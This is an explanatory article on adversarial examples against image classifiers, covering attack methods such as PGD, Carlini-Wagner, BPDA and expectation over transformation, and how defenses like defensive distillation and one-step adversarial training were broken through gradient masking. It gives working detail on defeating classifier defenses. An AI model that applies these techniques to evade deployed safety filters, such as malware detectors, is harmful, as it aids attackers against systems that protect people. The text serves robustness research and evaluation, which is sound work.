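# Why Single-Model Defenses Against Adversarial Examples Fail, and What Repeated Evaluations Have Shown

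## What is an adversarial example, and what must a defense do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the usual case, a classifier labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and the classifier then gives the photograph a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled every one an ostrich.

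Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US standards institute NIST, trace the idea, which is older than its name, to attacks on simple spam filters in 2004 and earlier. Since the 2013 result, researchers have tried to build classifiers that resist such inputs, with little success. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that most proposed defenses soon turn out to have been tested incorrectly or incompletely. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, still describes progress on small image perturbations as slow, and it regards them as a toy problem.

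### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1.

A classifier turns that list into a label. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class, called a logit, and converting the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses $x$ for the image, $Z(x)$ for the logits and $C(x)$ for the label.

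The loss, $L(x, y)$, is a number that measures how badly the network does on image $x$ when the true label is $y$. It is near zero when the network gives the true class a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each adjustable quantity changes. Training computes the gradient for the network's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker uses the same calculus, and often the same software, to compute the gradient for the pixels, then adjusts the pixels to raise the loss while leaving the weights unchanged.

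### How small is a small change?

An altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if its distance from $x$ is at most some limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, and the classifier gets $x'$ wrong. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

Three ways of measuring the distance are common:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255, the usual one on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker move every color value by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and puts no limit on how many values move.
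- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them, take the root.
- The ℓ0 distance counts how many pixels changed at all, by whatever amount.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Turning one pixel in a grayscale image from black to white gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1, the maximum when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ℓ2 distance of 1 as well. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.03 but an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. A claim of robustness is therefore of little use unless it specifies both a distance and a budget.

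The budget must also be small enough that a perturbation within it cannot change the true label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier could really reach that accuracy. Nobody expects real attackers to stay within an ℓ∞ ball, but Carlini and colleagues defend these budgets as a well-defined test. They argue that a defense that fails it will almost certainly have trouble with realistic attackers, although passing does not imply safety against them.

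### What the attacker knows

Altering the inputs to a trained model is called evasion. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade several common kinds of classifier, independently of Szegedy's group, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, though the work dates from 2013). Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning, which defenses against adversarial examples do not address.

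A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. At one extreme, a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defense. At the other, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Most defenses in this literature claim white-box robustness, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the enemy knows the system. A defender may still keep a small secret, like a cipher's key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract it.

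An attacker who knows a model's weights does not necessarily tailor the attack to its defense. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, call an attacker static if he runs existing methods without regard to the defense, and adaptive if he knows the defense and tailors the attack to it. This distinction explains much of the history of failed defenses. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against static attackers of very limited use, because anyone attacking a deployed defense will choose the attack after seeing it.

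An attacker without access to a model's weights can train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting examples against the original. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that those made for one model also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for a small digit-reading network and fed them to another with half as many units per layer. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, but made no errors on images with larger random noise. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. When Mądry and colleagues attacked a hardened CIFAR-10 network directly, its accuracy fell to 50.0%, but the same attack prepared on an independently trained copy only reduced it to 64.2%.

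### Two ways to find an adversarial example

The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker fixes the budget and searches within it for the image with the highest loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $y$ is its true label. $\nabla_x L$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one per pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from its value in the original image. Implementations also keep the values between 0 and 1, so the result is still an image.

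The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. A pixel value that starts at its original setting and keeps moving one way reaches the limit after four steps. The remaining steps allow the search to change direction, since the slopes at the new point may differ from those at the old one. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, so it needs little computation but is weak because it can't correct its direction.

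The Carlini and Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing the budget, the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label:

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$\delta$ is the change to the image and $\|\delta\|_p$ its size under the chosen distance. The condition on the right keeps all $n$ values within the legal range. The function $f$ measures how far the attack still has to go. In its simplest form it is the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the logit of the target class $t$, and it is zero once $t$ is in front:

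$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ 0\big)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the target label relative to keeping the distortion small. If $c$ is too small, the image barely changes, and if it is too large, the search reaches the target label with more distortion than necessary. A binary search finds a small value of $c$ for which the attack still succeeds. To find the closest image with any wrong label, the attacker can repeat this process for each wrong class and keep the result closest to the original.

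The choice of $f$ affects how well an attack works. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions and found that the quality of the adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss, which earlier attacks had mostly used. An attack can therefore do badly because it optimizes the wrong quantity, and its results then look the same as they would against a good defense.

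### Why tiny changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an argument that does not depend on neural networks. It applies to a classifier that computes a score by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, then answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. For example, such a classifier for CIFAR-10 images would have 3,072 inputs, and its weights might be a mix of 0.01 and −0.01.

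An attacker who wants to lower the score moves each input by 8/255 in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. One such move lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 moves together lower it by about 0.96.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each move and the sizes stay the same, about half the moves raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The remaining shift typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so the typical shift is 55 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The attacker's advantage over random changes therefore grows with the number of inputs. With four times as many inputs, the coordinated shift would be four times as large and the random one only twice as large.

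The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change per input that exactly reverses such a score $w^\top x$. It is $2|w^\top x| / \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, here 30.72. For an image with a score of 0.5, a full reversal takes about 8.3/255 per input, and half of that, a little over 4/255, brings the score to zero. Random noise of 8/255 per input would have to shift the score by nearly 29 standard deviations to bring it to zero.

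Real networks show the same gap between aimed and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to 0%. Testing a model on noisy images therefore reveals almost nothing about its adversarial robustness.

It is less settled how well the linear explanation applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves as a single linear function around an input. It found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the target logit rises almost linearly from an image to its adversarial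 version, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings are compatible because a function made of many short linear pieces can still rise at a fairly steady rate. A cautious reading is that many small aligned changes still add up in deep networks, even though the networks are not strictly linear around an input.

### Keeping score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker may alter each image within the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because that would require finding the worst allowed change to every image. Evaluators instead run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of images the classifier still gets right.

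The reported figure is therefore an upper bound. Mądry and colleagues give a good illustration with a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples. The budget is 8/255 throughout, and only the attack changes:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. If they had stopped at FGSM, they would have reported, in good faith, a robust accuracy ten points too high. The true figure is 45.8% or lower. Standard test suites such as AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, make such figures easier to compare, but the figures are still upper bounds.

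An evaluation has to report clean accuracy alongside accuracy under attack, because a classifier that answers "cat" to every input can't be manipulated but is useless. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks did end up predicting one fixed class.

### Three places to put a defense

A single-model defense protects one classifier, and its designer can intervene at three points.

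Hardened training changes how the network learns, with the aim of leaving fewer adversarial examples near ordinary images. The best-known form, adversarial training, feeds the network attacked images as it learns.

A pre-processing defense cleans the input before passing it to an unchanged network $f$. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write such a defense as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ alters the image only slightly and ideally removes the attacker's changes. A typical $g$ is a filter that removes noise.

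A detector tries to recognize altered images and reject them instead of labeling them correctly. The attacker must then produce an image that the model mislabels and the detector accepts. Detectors also reject some unaltered images by mistake, so their reported results need to include how many.

Some proposals combine these approaches. Feature squeezing, which He and colleagues examined, makes cruder copies of the image, one with fewer color levels and one with each pixel replaced by the median of its neighborhood. As pre-processing, it gives the classifier a crude copy. As detection, it runs the classifier on the original and both copies, and raises an alarm if the three sets of probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Squeezing is meant to change the classifier's output on an adversarial image but not on an ordinary one.

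### One attack is enough

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker can refute a defense by showing one way around it, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) makes the broader point that observation can reveal that a computer system is insecure but can never establish that an arbitrary system is secure.

With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, from 8 steps down to 8 steps up. That allows roughly 10^3,780 altered versions of one image, and an attacker needs only one that the model misclassifies. Random sampling is unlikely to find a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

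A defense may survive ten attacks because adversarial examples are rare near the test images, or because the attacks were the wrong ones or badly tuned. The attack software may also be faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that researchers often test attacks by flawed methods, and warns that robustness claims based on ineffective attacks may be invalid. Certified defenses settle the question with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the label, but they have drawbacks. Confidence in any other defense depends on how hard capable people have tried to break it.

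An attack disproves a defense's claim only if it stays within the limits the claim sets. If a defense claims robustness up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, the attacker has to succeed within that distance. A successful ℓ∞ attack may show that the defense has little practical worth, but it does not contradict the claim. An attack can also break a defense without reducing its accuracy to 0%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) aimed only to reduce accuracy well below what each defense's designers had reported.

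A defense can therefore fail by falling short of its own claim, for example if its designers report 80% robust accuracy and a better attack lowers it to 30%. It can also fail by meeting its claim but offering too little protection to rely on. The network in the table above has a claimed robust accuracy of 45.8%. Even if a new attack confirms that figure, the network still misclassifies more than half of the test images under attack. How much error is tolerable depends on the use. Very little is tolerable in a malware filter, because an attacker can keep editing a file until one version gets through.

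## Why did early defenses look strong when they were tested?

The first tests of defenses relied almost entirely on gradient-based attacks, such as FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. A defense may pass such a test because it has removed the adversarial examples near an image, or because it has left them in place but distorted the gradient, so that the attack changes the image in unhelpful directions or not at all.

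*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. For example, a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image, has no gradient for an attack to follow. Yet images that fool a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original too. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) also counts gradients that are too small, too noisy or point in the wrong direction, and warns that a defender may produce them without knowing it.

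### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks by training a small network to reproduce a large one's probabilities instead of the labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure as a defense. They reasoned that probabilities carry more information than labels. If the first network rates a badly written 7 as 60% a seven and 40% a one, the second learns that the two digits look alike. It should then fit single images less tightly and react less sharply to small changes.

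The procedure depends on a number called the temperature, $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The higher the temperature $T$, the more even the probabilities. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, records its probabilities for every training image, and trains the second network on those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender sets $T$ back to 1 before deploying the second network.

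Papernot and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They took 100 images from each and tried to push every image into each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
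| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 points. It also shrank the gradients. At temperature 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took the smaller gradients as evidence of a smoother network. They also argued that the defense would not start an arms race, because they could not see how an attacker who knew about it would adapt.

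They argued mathematically that raising $T$ shrinks every slope of the softmax output if the logits stay fixed, but the logits change during training. A network whose logits will be divided by 20 can reach the same confidence by making them 20 times larger, and that is roughly what happens.

A network with two classes shows the consequences. Its confidence in the right class depends only on the margin $m$, the right class's logit minus the wrong one's:

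$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

Suppose training at temperature 20 brings the network to 95% confidence on some image. Then $e^{-m/20} = 1/19$, so the margin $m$ is $20 \ln 19$, or about 58.9. An ordinary network, trained at temperature 1, reaches the same confidence with a margin of only 2.94.

Now the defender sets $T$ to 1 and leaves the margin at 58.9. The wrong class gets a probability of about $2.7 \times 10^{-26}$. Most networks compute with 32-bit numbers, which are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart just below 1, so the computer stores $p$ as exactly 1. The slope of $p$ with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, which the computer evaluates as $1 \times 0 = 0$. It multiplies by this zero to get each pixel's slope, so every pixel's slope is zero and PGD doesn't change the image.

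The label depends only on whether the margin is positive, and multiplying a number by 20 doesn't change its sign. If the distilled network's logits were simply 20 times an ordinary network's, both networks would give every image the same label and have the same adversarial examples. An attacker can therefore divide the logits by 20 before applying the softmax. The margin returns to 2.94, $p(1-p)$ becomes 0.0475, and the attack works again.

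Carlini and Wagner (2016) did essentially this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They first checked the explanation by measuring the logits. The absolute values of an image's ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary digit network and to 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. They then modified the few-pixel attack by dividing the logits by $T$ and making two smaller changes. Against the distilled network, the modified attack reached the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images by changing about 36 pixels. Against the ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. They said the comparison was not entirely fair, since they had tuned the changes to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

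The attack from Carlini and Wagner's longer paper of the same year compares logits directly, without passing through the softmax, so it needed no correction. It succeeded on every image under all three distances. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 change it needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on the digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a slight benefit given how small the changes are. Another experiment separates masking from robustness more clearly. They trained digit networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and ran both attacks on each. The old attack succeeded less often as temperature rose, as Papernot's group had reported, but the distance to the nearest adversarial example that the new attack found had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed after the division by $T$.

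Attackers can also use a substitute model to fool the distilled network. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and several of the same colleagues trained an undistilled substitute, ran FGSM on it and fed the resulting images to the distilled network. These images fooled the distilled network at every temperature tested, while running FGSM on it directly failed. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states that transfer can defeat any defense that disrupts the search for adversarial examples without correcting the wrong predictions. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade their original method and that gradient masking was the reason.

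The same rounding error can occur in undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on networks trained to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned ballots. In two of the networks, the first PGD step produced a gradient of exactly zero on all 500 filled bubbles tested, because the networks' confidence had rounded to 1.0. A different loss function removed the problem, but testing with PGD alone would have made these networks look more robust than they were.

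### Training on one-step attacks

Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples at every training step. In 2017, doing this with PGD, a multi-step attack, seemed to require too much computation for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had therefore trained a standard network, Inception v3, on a one-step attack. The trained network resisted one-step attacks well. Multi-step attacks still fooled it, but multi-step examples made on one model rarely fooled another, so the researchers expected the network to resist attackers who lacked access to its weights.

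*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* had hinted that attacking a network directly could understate its weakness. One digit network, trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, misclassified 10.12% of the images when the attacker ran FGSM on it directly with a budget of 0.3, but 38.54% when the attacker prepared the images on a substitute network. For a network trained with a budget of 0.3, the two rates were close, at 0.91% and 1.31%.

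Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, worked out what goes wrong. One-step training looks for the network $h$ that minimizes the average of

$$L\big(h(x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(h(x), y))),\ y\big)$$

The network $h$ appears twice in the formula, once as the classifier under attack and once inside the gradient that produces the attack. Training can therefore lower this quantity by making the network classify nearby images correctly, or by making the loss curve so sharply around each training image that the gradient there no longer gives the attack a useful direction. The formula does not favor the first outcome, which is real robustness, over the second. Tramèr and colleagues compare the result to reward hacking, in which a system meets its stated objective without achieving the intended goal.

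They tested the Inception v3 network from the earlier work and found signs of the bending. The one-step attack achieved about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), rather than vanishing as they do under distillation, but they pointed in the wrong direction.

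Tramèr and colleagues then tried to escape the bent region with a small random step. The attacker spends half the budget moving every pixel value up or down at random, computes the gradient at the new point, and spends the other half following it. This takes one gradient computation, like the one-step attack. Error rates on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/256, were:

| | Ordinary network | One-step-trained network |
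|---|---|---|
| No attack | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Worst transferred attack | 51.2% | 40.8% |

The defense looked strong because its error under the one-step attack was only 26.6% (right-hand column), less than five points above its error with no attack. Starting the attack with a random half-step raised the error to 64.8%. A random first step also worked better against the trained network than a first step along the gradient, so near the original image the gradient is less useful to an attacker than a random direction. Attacks prepared on an ordinary network and transferred to the trained one did more damage than the one-step attack on the trained network itself. Images made by attacking the one-step-trained network were also weaker than usual against other networks, which supports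 the view that it had learned to generate weak attacks rather than to withstand strong ones.

Their remedy is ensemble adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the defender randomly picks either the network being trained or one of a few fully trained networks, and generates the attacked images on it. The fully trained networks never change, so training the new network can't weaken the examples generated on them. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, these examples are a reasonable substitute for direct attacks on the new network.

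The defense reduced error considerably against attackers who could only transfer examples. In the best network, Inception ResNet v2, the worst transferred attack caused 27.0% error, compared with 34.5% after plain one-step training and 44.4% with no defense. The defended network's error with no attack was 20.2%. It came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defense competition at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. It scored 95.3%, compared with 97.9% accuracy on the unaltered images.

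The competition's scoring made defenses look stronger than they were because it averaged accuracy over all submitted attacks, including weak ones. The winner of the final round averaged 95.3%, but some attacks cut its accuracy to as little as 11.8%, and a real attacker would choose one of those.

Ensemble adversarial training never gave much protection against white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reported that multi-step attacks on the trained networks worked about as well as before, and *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) repeats this finding. Their theorem on black-box attacks assumes that future attacks will not be much stronger, on average, than those used in training. Later attacks did not meet that condition. Some carry momentum from step to step, and some compute the gradient on several altered copies of the image. Another, from *Skip Connections Matter*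 (2020), changes how the gradient flows through the connections that bypass a network's layers. All of these make the adversarial example less dependent on the particular network used to prepare it. In an April 2020 note added to their paper, Tramèr and colleagues reported that the skip-connection attack reduced their best ImageNet network to 22% accuracy. Five years later, an attack in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), prepared on two ordinary Inception networks, fooled that network 82.5% of the time and two related networks about 90% of the time.

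One-step training may work better than this history suggests. In the 2017 experiments, a digit network trained on the random-step attack scored above 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD. According to the 2020 note, however, Wong and colleagues later found that training on the same random-step attack produced networks about as robust as those trained on multi-step attacks, provided the step size was well chosen and training stopped early enough.

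### The ICLR 2018 study

By early 2018, researchers routinely tested new defenses with multi-step white-box attacks, and new defenses appeared to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, another major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out ensemble adversarial training because it claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the papers relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that comes from the defense's design, rather than being learned by the network as in one-step training. They identified three forms of obfuscated gradients and a way to overcome each.

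Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains an operation without a usable slope, or because of numerical errors. Suppose a pre-processor rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels. Nudging a pixel usually changes nothing, so the slope is zero. At the few points where the output jumps, there is no slope at all. The answer is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. For a defended classifier $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the pre-processor, the attacker proceeds as follows:

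1. Run the current image through the real $g$ and then through $f$, and compute the loss.
2. Work backward through $f$ in the usual way, which gives the slope of the loss for each pixel of the processed image $g(x)$.
3. On reaching $g$, use the slope of a smooth stand-in. Since $g$ changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing. Its slope is 1, so the slopes from the previous step carry over unchanged to the pixels of $x$.
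4. Take an ordinary PGD step and start again.

In symbols, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

Each slope is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps than usual, but over many steps the errors matter little. The forward pass must still use the real $g$. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack did far worse against one defense and failed completely against another, presumably because it was then targeting a different model from the defended one.

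Thermometer encoding, one of the defenses that BPDA broke, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and 80% when they added adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. The combined defense did worse than adversarial training alone because its designers had trained it against a weak attack of their own.

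Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use randomness each time they classify an image. One ImageNet defense resizes the image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attacker who computes the gradient for one combination gets an image that fools the defense under that combination and perhaps few others. The defense's designers attacked a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible.

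The answer, expectation over transformation (EOT), doesn't require all 12,528. The attacker wants an image that works on average over the random choice $t$, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

Against a randomized defense, the attacker draws several random transformations at each step, computes a gradient through each, and moves the image using the average. The attacker then draws new transformations for the next step, so that the image doesn't fit any particular set. This attack reduced the accuracy of a defense based on random resizing to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the defense misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat another defense, which switches off random units inside the network. Its designers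 had tested it with an attack that takes a single gradient step.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop before it classifies. Computing the gradient backward through the loop multiplies it by one slope per pass. Over 100 passes, a slope of 0.5 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about $10^{30}$, and a slope of 2 enlarges it by the same factor. Defense-GAN, a defense for handwritten digits, uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image of a digit. Given an input $x$, it runs a loop to search for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of $x$. The defense relies on the generator being unable to reproduce adversarial changes.

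Reparameterization avoids the loop by searching over $z$ instead of over pixels. The attacker first finds the $z$ whose image is closest to the original, then adjusts it to minimize

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier is wrong. The finished image is $G(z)$. Since the generator can produce it exactly, a perfect search would return it unchanged, and the attacker never has to compute a slope through the search. Athalye and colleagues found such images for every digit they tried, at about one and a half times the distortion needed to fool an undefended classifier. Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect, though, and shifts the image enough to spoil the attack. They fell back on BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. The defense thus owes its remaining accuracy to a flaw in its own search.

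The results for all nine defenses are below. The budget of 0.031 is 8/256, and the two ℓ2 budgets are normalized by the number of pixels. Where designers also combined a defense with adversarial training, the figures are for the defense alone.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Data and budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations (compression, rebuilding from clean patches and others) | Shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
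| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (random units off) | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image toward likelier ones) | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
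| Adversarial training with PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six defenses as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. They did not refute the claims for the last two defenses, although the claim for cascade adversarial training was very modest. Mądry's method keeps more than 70% accuracy at its smaller perturbation budget.

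### Signs that a gradient is misleading

Athalye and colleagues also describe five results that should make an evaluator suspicious, because none of them can happen if the attacks are working properly.

- One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks. A multi-step attack has every advantage of a single step and can correct its course as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. Someone who knows the weights can do everything an outsider can, including training a substitute. Thermometer encoding's designers had this evidence in their own paper, where transferred examples cut accuracy to 67% and their white-box attack stopped at 80%.
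- Attacks with no limit on distortion fail on some images. Without a limit, the attacker may turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so any classifier should fall every time. In Defense-GAN's original tests, an unlimited attack fooled the weakest version only 30% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes are a very inefficient way to fool a classifier. If 100,000 random tries succeed where the gradient fails, the gradient is leading the attack away from examples that exist.
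- A larger budget doesn't bring more success. Every image allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so success should never fall, and a much larger budget should raise it substantially. In one of the ballot-reading networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, a stronger variant of PGD gave results that did not rise steadily as the budget grew.

Evaluators can also run an attack that uses no gradients. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only the label the model returns. It starts from an image the model misclassifies and gradually moves it toward the original image, keeping only the moves that leave it misclassified. Defensive distillation gave no significant protection against this attack.

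These checks mostly show whether a network has masking, not how much. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes several measures of the amount of masking. They need little computation and could let evaluators compare networks without designing a new attack for each. Finding none of the five signs is weaker evidence that masking is absent than finding one is that it is present, since Athalye and colleagues say their list may not cover every case.

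## Why did later defenses fail even after their authors attacked them?

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defense usually tried to break it themselves first. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no defenses were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, one third were in 2018, and nearly all were in 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses themselves and found all of them much less robust than their designers had reported.

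In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a commentary on the project, Carlini (2020) found that only three of the thirteen papers lacked a real adaptive attack. He had expected to find that defenses had undeniably improved, but they failed for much the same reasons as the ICLR 2018 defenses, mostly because they made gradients hard to follow. Several of the papers had included long arguments that their defenses did not do this.

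The evaluators chose defenses that had passed review at one of three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS) and that each illustrated a distinct idea. If two defenses shared an idea, or looked likely to fail in the same situations, the evaluators took only one. For twelve of the thirteen papers, the authors replied and confirmed the results.

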